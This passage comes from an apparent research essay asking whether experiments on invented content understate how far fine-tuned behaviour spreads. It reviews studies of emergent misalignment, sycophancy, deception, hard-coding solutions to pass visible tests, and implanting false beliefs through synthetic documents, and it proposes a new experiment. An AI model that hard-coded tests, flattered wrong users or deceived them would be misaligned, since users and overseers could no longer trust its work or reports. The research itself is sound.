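*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) separates specific from general effects more clearly. Gemma-4-E4B models that had learned to see themselves as worthless mentioned their own needs 6.9 percentage points less often than models that had learned the opposite. The difference was only 0.6 and 1.7 points for two other pairs of negative and positive beliefs, so this effect depended mostly on the belief's specific content. Confidence, trust and giving up on hard problems depended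 mainly on whether the belief was positive or negative. Contrary to the prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often. An invented belief that is neither flattering nor unpleasant would presumably produce little of the general effect, even if the model learned it perfectly.

Familiar content isn't always easier to instil, because it may contradict what the model already knows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on many synthetic documents about false facts. A model taught that people bake cakes at 450°F used this temperature when writing oven software, and the belief affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Most such beliefs survived arguments against them, but those that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve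 physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Nothing in the pretraining data contradicts the existence of the Eternal Blade, so Gramenism avoids this kind of conflict with the model's prior. A comparison between familiar and invented content therefore has to account for whether the prior supports or opposes the familiar version. Safety training that goes against habits from pretraining might resemble the inverse cube law, which the prior opposes, more than Catholicism.

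It is also harder to tell what a model has learned when it states a value. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to play a character could make it speak fluently in that role while barely changing what its activations represented as true. Emergent misalignment changed this representation broadly, well outside the harmful training domain. The models in the religion experiment could have refused requests whether they had adopted the faith or were only playing a believer. If they were only playing, there is less reason to expect the faith to affect their behaviour in other roles.

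### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to train one model on an arbitrary marker and another on a meaningful trait, make sure both learn equally well in the training domain, and then compare how far the marker and the trait spread. Mehri and Schütze's work meets the equal-learning condition, but all its labels were arbitrary. The religion experiment had familiar and invented versions, but the models hadn't learned them equally well.

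The post *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms* suggests another approach by describing a way to tie an arbitrary trait to a persona. The method freezes an adapter that makes a model broadly misaligned, then trains the underlying model to love owls while the adapter is attached. After this training, the model also showed a love of owls when other harmful datasets made it misaligned. The post doesn't mention matching how well the models learned their training tasks, but the method could give researchers two models that differ mainly in whether a love of owls is connected to a persona. They could then give both models the same training on owls and see whether only the model with that connection becomes misaligned.

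## How invented content becomes attached to existing concepts

The owl method deliberately ties an arbitrary trait to a persona. Training can also create similar ties unintentionally, because a model has to represent an invented word or rule using what it has already learned. Invented content usually starts with some concepts attached and picks up others during training, contrary to the assumption behind the objection that it has none.

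### New words for old concepts

For each token in its vocabulary, a language model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which is all the rest of the network receives when it reads the token. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a model new words. They added a token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open chat model with 4 billion parameters, and trained only that token's embedding. Each training example contained a question, a request that used the new word to name a kind of answer, and an answer of that kind. These answers all had one property, such as flattering the user. The model's ordinary answers served as examples of what to avoid.

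Neologism learning trains a new word without changing the network, so it can't teach the network a new skill. If the new word reliably produces flattery, the model could already flatter, and training has found an input that makes it do so.

Hewitt and colleagues tested each word on 100 new questions and calculated:

share of gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) ÷ (score of the training answers − usual score)

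They also asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description.

| Property of the answers | Gap closed by the new word | Gap closed by the model's description |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% |
| Short | 105% | 110% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% |
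| Average | 92% | 83% |

A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training answers. The weak result for long answers may be due more to the model's limits than to the word's limits, since a plain English description did hardly any better.

The method also worked for more complicated properties. On four of five themes from an existing benchmark, such as references to islands, the new word did about as well as a written description of the theme, or better. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples in Gemma's prompt instead of training an embedding, the results were much worse.

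A model's associations with a word can differ from a person's. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers would not expect the word to have this effect. A researcher who picks a word because it sounds neutral could therefore be wrong about what it evokes in the model.

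These new words had an advantage over klarbus and pimjons, because every training example displayed the property the word was supposed to name. "A klarbu is a pimjon" connects one invented word to another, so it gives the model little reason to link either to something familiar. If a dataset used "torvane" only in requests that sounded like requests for poison, the word might well come to stand for poison, even without a definition. This is an inference from a special case, since ordinary fine-tuning can change the whole network and usually represents an invented word with existing tokens instead of adding a new one.

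### Labels with and without a meaning

Researchers can test whether a label's meaning affects generalization by changing the inoculation prompt while keeping the training answers the same. *Inoculation Prompting* compares four system prompts for training on insecure code. Two reduced emergent misalignment. One called the assistant malicious and evil, and the other said that the assistant's code often had a subtle error but that it was otherwise helpful and honest. The two that did not reduce it were a meaningless string of characters and a placebo, which copied most of the subtle-error prompt but replaced the error with a harmless remark that users often ask for code.

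All four prompts stayed the same throughout training, so a fixed prompt alone wasn't enough to contain the misalignment in this experiment, though fixed wording does confine behaviour in other experiments.

A prompt can also refer to an invented thing by its general type. In another experiment from the same paper, the training data contained insecure code only when an invented trigger string appeared in the request. An inoculation prompt that named the string greatly weakened the string's later effect, and so did a prompt that said the assistant was evil only when "an unusual token" appeared. A prompt that just said the assistant was evil weakened the effect much less. The string had no meaning of its own, but it still belonged to the familiar category of unusual text in a message.

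Models can associate even arbitrary-looking content with malice. The researchers fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Telling the model during training that it was malicious and evil reduced the effect, which suggests that it had connected strange tastes with bad character. A researcher who wanted to train a harmless, arbitrary behaviour might easily have chosen strange tastes in music.

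In the most relevant test, researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an invented association, answering in capital letters when the system prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned the model on answers that were both capitalized and in Spanish, using one of these prompts throughout. If "You are Bob" had come to imply Spanish, fine-tuning with that prompt should have inoculated the model against Spanish, and the model should later have answered in capitalized English.

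This worked about as well as the explicit prompt "You always speak in Spanish". The prompt "You are Alice" was weaker. It made lower-case Spanish answers more likely, as intended, but their average log-probability levelled off at around −5, a probability of about 0.7%. According to the paper, prompts that rely on a taught fact work only after the model has been taught that fact. Fine-tuning can therefore give an invented name enough meaning to change what the model learns next, although one success and one partial success don't show how reliably this happens.

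Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, separated a label's meaning from its novelty more carefully. They replaced the English inoculation prompt with a single new token and compared three versions. They first trained one token by neologism learning on matched pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. The copied token kept the embedding of the word "thing", and the random token got a random embedding. They then fine-tuned three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the unwanted trait was hard-coding, or writing a program that passes only the test shown in the request. Half of the training examples were clean and had no label.

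| Label during training | Hard-coding, Qwen | Hard-coding, Gemma | Hard-coding, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 96.3% | 98.5% | 87.1% |
| Copied token | 16.7% | 35.0% | 65.6% |
| Random token | 17.7% | 22.1% | 63.4% |
| Trained token | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| English prompt | 4.3% | 5.7% | 5.6% |

The figures show how often the models hard-coded solutions to new problems that lacked the label. The untrained tokens helped a lot in two of the three models, so a label can have an effect without having a meaning. This is probably partly because the clean examples lacked the token, so the models could use it to tell the two kinds of example apart. Giving the token a meaning made a large further difference, especially in OLMo.

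Meaning mattered less in other tasks. For bad advice about sports and finance, the average danger score without the label, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.152 for the copied token and 0.129 for the trained one. The two differed clearly across repeated runs in only three of six comparisons. The hard-coding result also varied by chance. Four tokens that Africa and Holmes trained in the same way for Qwen gave rates between 4% and 14%, and the worst was barely better than the copied token.

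The strength of the trained token's meaning is also unclear. In Qwen before any harmful fine-tuning, the token multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by roughly 2 to 5, while the English prompt multiplied them by at least 50. If inoculation works only by evoking the trait, a token with such a weak effect should have been a poor label. Most of the token's training was in recognizing and naming the trait, which may matter more than evoking it.

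Even the untrained tokens had effects that ordinary text could at least partly reproduce. After Qwen learned to give reckless sports advice under the copied token, typing "thing" brought the behaviour back almost as effectively as the token itself. The random token had no connection with any word, but typing the letter "z" brought back part of the behaviour learned under it. Across the models and seeds that Africa and Holmes measured, a single random token from the ordinary vocabulary could reproduce 45 to 100% of the change that an untrained token made to a model's internal state, compared with 12 to 40% of the change made by a trained token.

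A model may respond to an arbitrary input much as it responds to some ordinary input, and the experimenter hasn't chosen which one. This is a problem for any experiment that uses random strings to remove the influence of pretraining.

### How random tags acquire a reputation

A label can also pick up a meaning during an experiment from nothing more than a pattern in the data. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with two tags, each a random string of six characters. Their main experiment used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and had three steps:

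1. They gave famous people random aliases and trained the model on definitions, such as a tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the second tag never did, so an alias that was supposed to mean Socrates might belong to someone who had lived in the UK.
2. They trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This time there were no questions, so the tags were the only clue to whether a definition was reliable.
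3. They asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions about aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs with different random strings. The model later made less use of the definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had fitted both kinds equally well during training.

In a variation, the reliable tag marked true definitions only 95% of the time, and the unreliable tag marked false ones only 95% of the time. The model then relied on the tag more than on the facts, using false definitions with the usually reliable tag more than true definitions with the usually unreliable tag.

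Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it insightful to interpret the tags as having come to mean "true" and "false", which would attach them to concepts from pretraining. They don't consider this a proper explanation, though, because it wouldn't have let them predict the result. Their other experiments also give reasons for doubt. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one. That is odd if the reliable tag meant "true", and they are unsure how to explain it. In another test, they skipped the first step and used the real words "is" and "is not" as tags. The familiar meanings helped when they asked for names but not when they asked about facts such as where the person had lived.

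The effect also appeared, weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on only tags, aliases, numbers and yes-or-no answers. That model started with no concept of honest or dishonest sources, so it must have formed the distinction from the data, as Askin and colleagues' model may also have done. Even if an experiment rules out every concept from pretraining, the model may still form concepts from the experiment's own training data.

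This could easily happen by accident. Suppose a dataset presents its invented facts in one format and its ordinary answers in another, and the answers contradict the facts. The model might learn to discount anything in the first format, and the invented behaviour would then spread poorly for reasons unrelated to its content.

### Whether the model takes the content for fiction

Even content with no meaning that anyone gave it may belong to a category that the model knows well, namely things that somebody made up. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked Qwen3-8B whether various things were "real or fictional". They used 24 invented names, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, and matched each with a real thing of the same type, such as olivine and the Irrawaddy River. For each name, they calculated:

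probability of being real = P("real") ÷ (P("real") + P("fictional"))

On average, the unmodified model gave the invented names a 0.008 probability of being real, compared with 0.946 for the real names. Famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts, got 0.002. The model therefore rated orrenite almost as unlikely to be real as Hogwarts, though orrenite was presumably not in its training data.

The question allowed only two answers, so a model with no idea what orrenite is couldn't say so. The real names were also fairly well known. A real but very obscure village might have scored as low as the invented ones, which would mean the model was detecting unfamiliarity rather than invention. Even so, the result makes it hard to assume that an invented name has no prior associations for a model. A model may interpret training on invented content through its existing concept of "fictional", although Sutradhar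 and Roger didn't test this.

If a model does treat the content as fiction, it could learn that believers in the Eternal Blade refuse to plant lawns in roughly the way it knows that wizards go to Hogwarts. The lesson might then affect stories and role-play but not how the assistant treats ordinary requests. An invented task would then understate how broadly training generalizes because the model already has a concept of fiction, rather than because it lacks a relevant concept. Treating the content as fiction can't prevent all generalization, since 1a3orn's model refused most of the requests that a Gramenist should. Nobody seems to have asked that model whether it considered Gramenism real.

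Fine-tuning can also change whether a model treats an invented name as real. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents that treated a single false fact as true. The average probability these models assigned to the invented names being real was 0.343, up from 0.008 before fine-tuning. The documents weren't about orrenite or the Ondari River, so training on one fabrication had made the models more likely to treat other fabrications as real.

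This looks like made-up content spreading broadly through an existing distinction between real and fictional. A cruder explanation is a general push toward the word "real". Although the probability for famous fictional things rose only from 0.002 to 0.063, the odds rose roughly 34-fold, compared with about 65-fold for the invented names. These odds are rough because they come from averages, but they suggest that a general push could account for much of the change.

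Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates a model's activations into the words they point toward, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" just after the model had read a claim. In the original model, the count averaged 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. In the models trained on a false fact, it fell to 0.006 for that fact but was still 0.324 for the false facts used to train the other models. Training can therefore largely remove this internal sign of falsehood for one claim while leaving much of it for others. Researchers can't assume that a fine-tuned model still treats invented content as fiction, or that it has stopped doing so.

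*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a self-described speculative forum post, applies a similar idea to safety training. It argues that capable models will recognize that synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs are fabricated, and may come to distrust the developers who wrote them. The post cites the experiment with random tags as evidence that models treat documents differently depending on their quality. A commenter replied that Slocum and colleagues found that a source's reliability made little or no difference to how well synthetic documents implanted beliefs. The post's author answered that these experiments were too small to settle the matter. By the author's count, Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens and Krasheninnikov and colleagues about 2 million, compared with 11 billion tokens of synthetic text in alignment pretraining.

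The post contains no experiment, and its prediction about distrust goes far beyond the evidence. But it points to a weakness in the contrast between invented tasks and safety training. Developers also write fiction for safety training, such as Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs. If models handle obvious fabrications differently, some safety training should have the same problem. An experiment on invented content would then resemble safety training more closely than the objection implies.

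### Describing a task by its concepts

Calling a task prior-free, which suggests that pretraining either helps or doesn't, is less informative than listing the concepts that could help the behaviour spread and checking each against three conditions: the model represents it in a form that training can use, the training examples evoke it, and the test prompts evoke it. Mehri and Schütze's inert facts fail the first condition. Training examples about Klarbus evoke almost no familiar concepts, so nearly all of those concepts fail the second. A concept that the training examples evoke but the test prompts don't fails the third, and it won't help the behaviour spread to that test.

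The minimum-weight calculation extends easily to several concepts. If each feature has one strength in the training examples and another in the test prompt, the output is:

output = sum of (training strength × test strength) ÷ sum of (training strength)²

Suppose we train one model to refuse requests that break Gramenist rules, another to refuse requests for help with arsenic, and a third to refuse requests to "bren a torvane". We then test all three on two new requests, using made-up numbers for how strongly each request evokes a concept. The first request would break another religion's food rule and evokes religious rules at strength 2. The second asks for help forging a prescription and evokes harm at strength 3. Both also evoke the assistant's role at strength 1.

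| Trained refusals | Religious rules | Harm | Assistant's role | Own subject | Output on food rule | Output on forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramenist rules | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Arsenic | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Torvane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Gramenist task generalizes almost as well as the arsenic task, but to different areas. It generalizes well to food rules but hardly to forgery, so testing it on only one of them would give a misleading picture of how well invented content generalizes. The torvane task generalizes equally to both because it shares only the assistant's role with them. For the same reason, it generalizes better to forgery than the Gramenist task does, even though it involves fewer familiar concepts.

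Mixing in ordinary conversations that evoke none of the other features would again remove the contribution of the assistant's role. The Gramenist task would then score 0.80 on the food rule and 0 on forgery, the arsenic task would score 0 on the food rule and 0.90 on forgery, and the torvane task would score 0 on both. The torvane task comes closest to the kind of task the objection is about, but only after this change to the training data, and only if its words don't evoke anything the researchers missed.

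## Measuring how much a prior-free task understates

In the minimum-weight calculation, the behaviour a model learned from the torvane task did not spread to either new request once the training data included ordinary conversations. The same result in a real experiment would be harder to interpret, because the model might have kept the behaviour to its training domain or might have changed elsewhere in ways the test didn't detect.

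### What a test can detect

Reckless medical advice has an obvious equivalent in home repairs, such as telling someone to rewire a socket without turning off the power. But if a model learns to decline requests to "bren a torvane", it is unclear what the equivalent behaviour would be in a conversation about blood pressure. An experimenter can count refusals that mention torvanes, but a model that had become slightly more cautious about everything would still score close to 0.

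The choice of test matters greatly even for familiar behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* compares two ways of scoring the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs. One used instructions written for each subject, which listed typical dangers such as skipping prescribed medication. The other used the general alignment and coherence scores from the original work on insecure code. The subject-specific instructions classified 25.4% of the answers as unsafe, and the general scores only 4.3%. Almost all the disagreements were over answers that only the subject-specific instructions classified as unsafe.

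The researchers also compared models trained on bad medical advice with models trained on good medical advice. In 11 comparisons, the difference in unsafe advice about home repairs was 34 to 96 percentage points with the subject-specific instructions and roughly 0 to 10 points with the general scores. Someone who used only the general scores could have concluded that the behaviour hardly spread. The gap doesn't show which method is right, but nobody could write subject-specific instructions for brenning.

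A test can also miss broad generalization if it measures the wrong behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code or wrong mathematics on average gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use. Yet the models trained on insecure code became more likely to stereotype people, and those trained on wrong mathematics became more deceptive.

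An experiment on an invented behaviour needs a definition of what counts as that behaviour in every test domain, and a broad set of tests for changes that nobody predicted. Without both, a low score is weak evidence that the behaviour stayed narrow.

### In-domain and out-of-domain rates

The in-domain rate is how often a trained behaviour appears on prompts like the training prompts, and the out-of-domain rate is how often it appears on prompts from other domains. A model that has barely learned a behaviour can't show much of it anywhere, so comparing out-of-domain rates alone can mislead.

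*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* describes a regular relationship between the two rates. It uses the probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. After this conversion, the rates fall close to a straight line:

probit(out-of-domain rate) = intercept + slope × probit(in-domain rate)

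The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice or on sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). They varied the learning rate over a very wide range, so the models learned almost nothing in some runs and learned the behaviour thoroughly in others. When they trained all the layers, a single line fitted the results from all five models well for each pair of training and test domains. Some of this fit is unsurprising, since a behaviour that a model learns more strongly will usually appear more often elsewhere too. The fact that different models mostly shared the same line is more informative.

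For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was roughly 0.6 to 0.7, depending on the scoring method. For sycophancy, the slope was close to 1 and the intercept close to 0, so the behaviour was about as common in new domains as in the training domain.

Sycophancy may spread unusually easily, but a simpler possibility is that the models responded to the form of the prompts. In both sycophancy examples that the paper prints, the user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief. If the test prompts in other domains had the same form, the models could have done this without any general tendency to flatter.

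The choice of layers also mattered for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. For sycophancy, the choice made little difference.

The lines are useful but imprecise. When the researchers predicted one model's out-of-domain rates from a line fitted to the other four, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. Some models also departed from the shared pattern. For unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, OLMo-3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A line borrowed from another model is therefore a poor way to measure a small difference between familiar and invented content.

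### A hypothetical comparison

Both traits in that work were familiar, so the lines for invented behaviour are unknown. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a familiar trait has an intercept of −0.8 and a slope of 0.7, while an invented one has an intercept of −1.8 and a slope of 0.3. The probit of 90% is 1.28. At a 90% in-domain rate, the two traits give:

familiar: −0.8 + 0.7 × 1.28 = 0.10, which converts back to about 54%

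invented: −1.8 + 0.3 × 1.28 = −1.42, which converts back to about 8%

The same calculation gives these out-of-domain rates at other levels of learning:

| In-domain rate | Familiar trait | Invented trait |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 8% |
| 60% | 27% | 4% |
| 20% | 8% | 2% |

With these numbers, the prior-free task understates the spread by 46 percentage points when the model shows both behaviours 90% of the time in the training domain, but by only 23 points when it shows them 60% of the time. How much the task understates the spread therefore depends on how well the model has learned.

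Unequal learning can hide much of a real difference. If the model learned the invented rule to 90% but the familiar trait to only 60%, the out-of-domain rates would be 8% and 27%, a gap of 19 points instead of 46. If it showed the familiar trait only 20% of the time, the gap would disappear.

Unequal learning can also make familiarity appear to matter when it doesn't. Suppose the invented rule followed the same line as the familiar trait, but the model learned the rule to 60% and the trait to 90%. The rule would appear to spread half as far, at 27% compared with 54%. This might have happened with the Gramenist model, since it hadn't fully learned its religion.

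An experimenter can avoid this problem by training several versions of each model, from weakly to strongly trained, and comparing versions with the same in-domain rate. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* compares early- and late-layer training this way, pairing runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most 2 points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the late layers instead of the early ones lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points. In the 376 comparisons where both runs had in-domain rates of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points. Experimenters can therefore miss a large difference in spread if they compare only weakly trained models, so the comparison should include runs that learned both behaviours well.

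Rates of exactly 0 cause a further problem, because their probit is minus infinity. The usual solution is to add half a success:

adjusted rate = (number of successes + 0.5) ÷ (number of answers + 1)

A behaviour's probit becomes about −3.0 if it never appears in 396 answers about home repairs, and about −2.5 if it never appears in 85 answers about social problems. This difference matters little for a trait that is common out of domain. But an invented rule might score 0 in many runs, and the fitted line would then partly reflect how many questions the experimenter asked.

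### Controls

Equal learning isn't enough, since fine-tuning on a subject can change a model's behaviour whatever the answers contain. A matched control keeps the prompts and replaces the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports this comparison on a large scale, with eight models and 13 harmful datasets. That gave 104 harmful fine-tunes and 104 controls. For each of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, the researchers calculated:

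shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model misbehaves every time. The harmful fine-tunes had an average shift of 0.233. The controls, which were fine-tuned on good answers about the same subjects, had an average shift of −0.023, so they behaved about as well as before fine-tuning.

Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code was the only control with a large shift, at 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset was the only control that used different prompts from its harmful partner, so some of the shift may have come from training on code in general. But the other seven models trained on secure code showed no such shift, and Ministral changed the most after harmful training, so the outlier may have more to do with that model than with the prompts.

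A matched control for an invented refusal rule would keep every request, including the invented words, and replace the refusals with ordinary answers of similar length. A familiar rule would need its own control. The experimenter could then subtract each control's out-of-domain rate from its rule's rate before comparing the two rules, which would remove the effect of training on strange vocabulary.

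A control can't reveal that the main fine-tuning failed. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001 over the harmful datasets. Two of those datasets directly trained hallucination and sycophancy, which the benchmark measures, and the model's rates of these behaviours didn't rise either. These checks used few questions, but they suggest that the model hadn't learned the behaviours, rather than that it resisted emergent misalignment. The researchers suggest that their form of LoRA left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched.

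### Damage to the test models

Training a model to have an artificial behaviour may also damage it in unrelated ways. It might follow instructions less reliably or bring up its training material where it doesn't belong, while its score on a standard knowledge test stays the same. A comparison between familiar and invented content could then mostly reflect which dataset did more damage.

Some of the fine-tuned models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* were clearly damaged. Training on wrong legal advice lowered scores on multiple-choice science questions by an average of 10.6 points. The share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, by as much as 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B. The benchmark excludes incoherent answers from its misalignment rates, so a badly damaged model is scored on fewer and possibly unrepresentative answers. Damage probably explains little of the overall result, because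 changes in capability were only weakly related to changes in behaviour. It is a greater worry for Ministral, which lost 6.7 points of capability and had the largest shift.

One way to limit damage is to penalize the model for changing its predictions on other text. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes using a KL term as this penalty while teaching models the invented verb "blorked". The researchers also trained 40 copies of each type of model, so an accident in one run is less likely to determine the result.

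But a KL penalty could interfere with a measurement of spread. Soligo and colleagues used a KL term to confine misalignment to its training domain. A penalty meant only to prevent damage could have the same effect, especially if it is computed on text that resembles the test questions. An experiment that used the penalty for invented content but not for familiar content would be biased toward finding that invented content spreads less. It seems safer to train both models without the penalty, measure capability and coherence separately, and discard pairs in which one model is much more damaged than the other.

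### Teaching a concept before fine-tuning

A familiar trait and an invented rule differ in many ways besides familiarity, so even a careful comparison of the two can't isolate the effect of familiarity. It is better to keep the behaviour the same and change whether the model has the concept. Researchers could teach an invented concept to one model but not another, then fine-tune both on the same narrow examples and test them in other situations. The cheese experiment, which Anthropic describes as a toy example, has a similar structure, but it mainly compared two explanations for the same preferences.

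Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which a Charter of seven rules governs which ships the model chooses for trade routes. They first trained one model on documents about the Charter and a control model on unrelated text, then trained both on examples that followed five of the rules. The two models learned these five rules equally well, so unequal learning can't explain differences in how they applied the other two.

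| Model | Followed the other two rules, without Charter documents | Followed the other two rules, with Charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 37% |

The documents helped, but the models still broke the other two rules about half the time or more. The gains were smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' demonstrations of these two rules with descriptions of the same total length.

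These gains are not a pure measure of spread, because the documents also taught the two rules directly. GLM might have followed them more often even without practising the other five. To separate the effects, we need to know how models with and without the documents behave before the narrow fine-tuning:

effect of the concept on spread = (taught, after − taught, before) − (withheld, after − withheld, before)

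Suppose GLM's rates before practising the five rules had been 45% with the documents and 17% without them. These two figures are invented. The documents' effect on spread would then be (53 − 45) − (19 − 17) = 6 points, and the other 28 points of the 34-point gain would have come directly from the documents.

The effect of teaching a concept may also be fragile. In another experiment, the Charter model trained on examples in which following the Charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the Charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the Charter, and the rate fell to 13%. A small share of careless examples in the fine-tuning data could therefore hide the influence of a concept the model had learned.

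The two versions of the model still discussed and endorsed the Charter about equally often. Running Mehri and Schütze's classifier test before the narrow fine-tuning would therefore be a better check on a taught concept than questioning the model.

### A more decisive experiment

The Charter is made up, but the models know a lot about its egalitarian principles and about profit, its rival. A cleaner test would use a property with no common name or moral content that people can still recognize in any domain. For example, a plan could be called "dorvish" if its last step undoes its first. Taking the lid off a pot, stirring the soup and putting the lid back is dorvish. So is unfreezing a bank card, buying a ticket and freezing the card again.

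The experiment would have four steps:

1. Train one model on many documents that use "dorvish" correctly for plans in many domains. Train a second model on the same documents with the word attached to plans at random.
2. Fine-tune both models on cooking plans. When a lid comes off and goes back on, the assistant ends its reply with "gorvel". When the lid stays off, it ends its reply normally.
3. Continue until both models follow the rule equally often on new cooking plans.
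4. Test both on plans about medicine, money and travel, half of them dorvish.

The cooking examples fit a rule of saying "gorvel" when a lid goes back on just as well as a rule of saying it when a plan is dorvish. Neither the fine-tuning data nor the test should contain the word "dorvish", so that the models can't use it as a cue. Some of the non-dorvish test plans should include phrases such as "put it back", in case the models have learned to respond to those words. Since the documents never mention "gorvel", they can't directly teach the models to say it, which avoids the problem with the Charter's last two rules.

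If existing concepts spread the behaviour to new domains, the model taught the concept should differ from the one that wasn't. Teaching the concept should make no difference if the behaviour spreads through shared inputs such as the chat template.

| Comparison in new domains | If concepts carry the behaviour | If shared inputs carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept taught or withheld | "Gorvel" more common when taught | About the same |
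| Dorvish or other plans | Mostly after dorvish plans | About as common after both |
| Usual or changed chat template | Little difference | Much less common with the changed template |
| Cooking plans with normal replies included in training or left out | Little difference | Much more common when left out |

Both routes could operate at once. If "gorvel" followed 40% of dorvish plans in the model that learned the concept and 15% in the model that didn't, the concept would account for 25 percentage points and the other 15 would need another explanation. Some of those 15 points could still come from concepts, because the model that didn't learn this one might work out the general rule from the lids or from its existing idea of undoing something.

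A positive result would be easier to interpret than a negative one. Models are trained on an enormous amount of text involving the concept of harm, and a few million words about dorvish plans might not teach a comparable concept. If teaching made no difference, the researchers would need to show that the model represented the concept clearly before concluding that concepts don't matter. The result could also depend on the training method. In one Gemma model, Baines and colleagues found that Charter documents raised Charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

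This experiment tests whether one trained reply spreads. Researchers could also test whether training on one habit produces another, as in emergent misalignment. They could train one model on documents about an invented people, the Orvans, who say "gorvel" after dorvish plans and always mention a plan's cost before its benefits. The comparison model's documents would assign the two habits to different peoples. After fine-tuning on "gorvel" alone, the researchers would check whether the first model had also started to mention costs first. Because its documents describe both habits, they would need to use the before-and-after formula.

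### Conclusions that would hold either way

Some findings from prior-free tasks don't depend on which account is right. 1a3orn's experiment would still show that a model can sometimes move from stated beliefs to refusals without specific examples to copy. Lampinen and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with prompting would still be valid for their invented facts, because both methods had the same disadvantage.

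Predictions about how far safety training will spread are less certain. If the taught concept made a large difference to the spread, narrow spread from an arbitrary rule would be weak evidence that training a model to be honest about medicine will leave it dishonest about code. If shared inputs explained most of the spread, an arbitrary rule could be a reasonable guide, provided the experiment used the same chat template as the safety training and a similar mix of training data.
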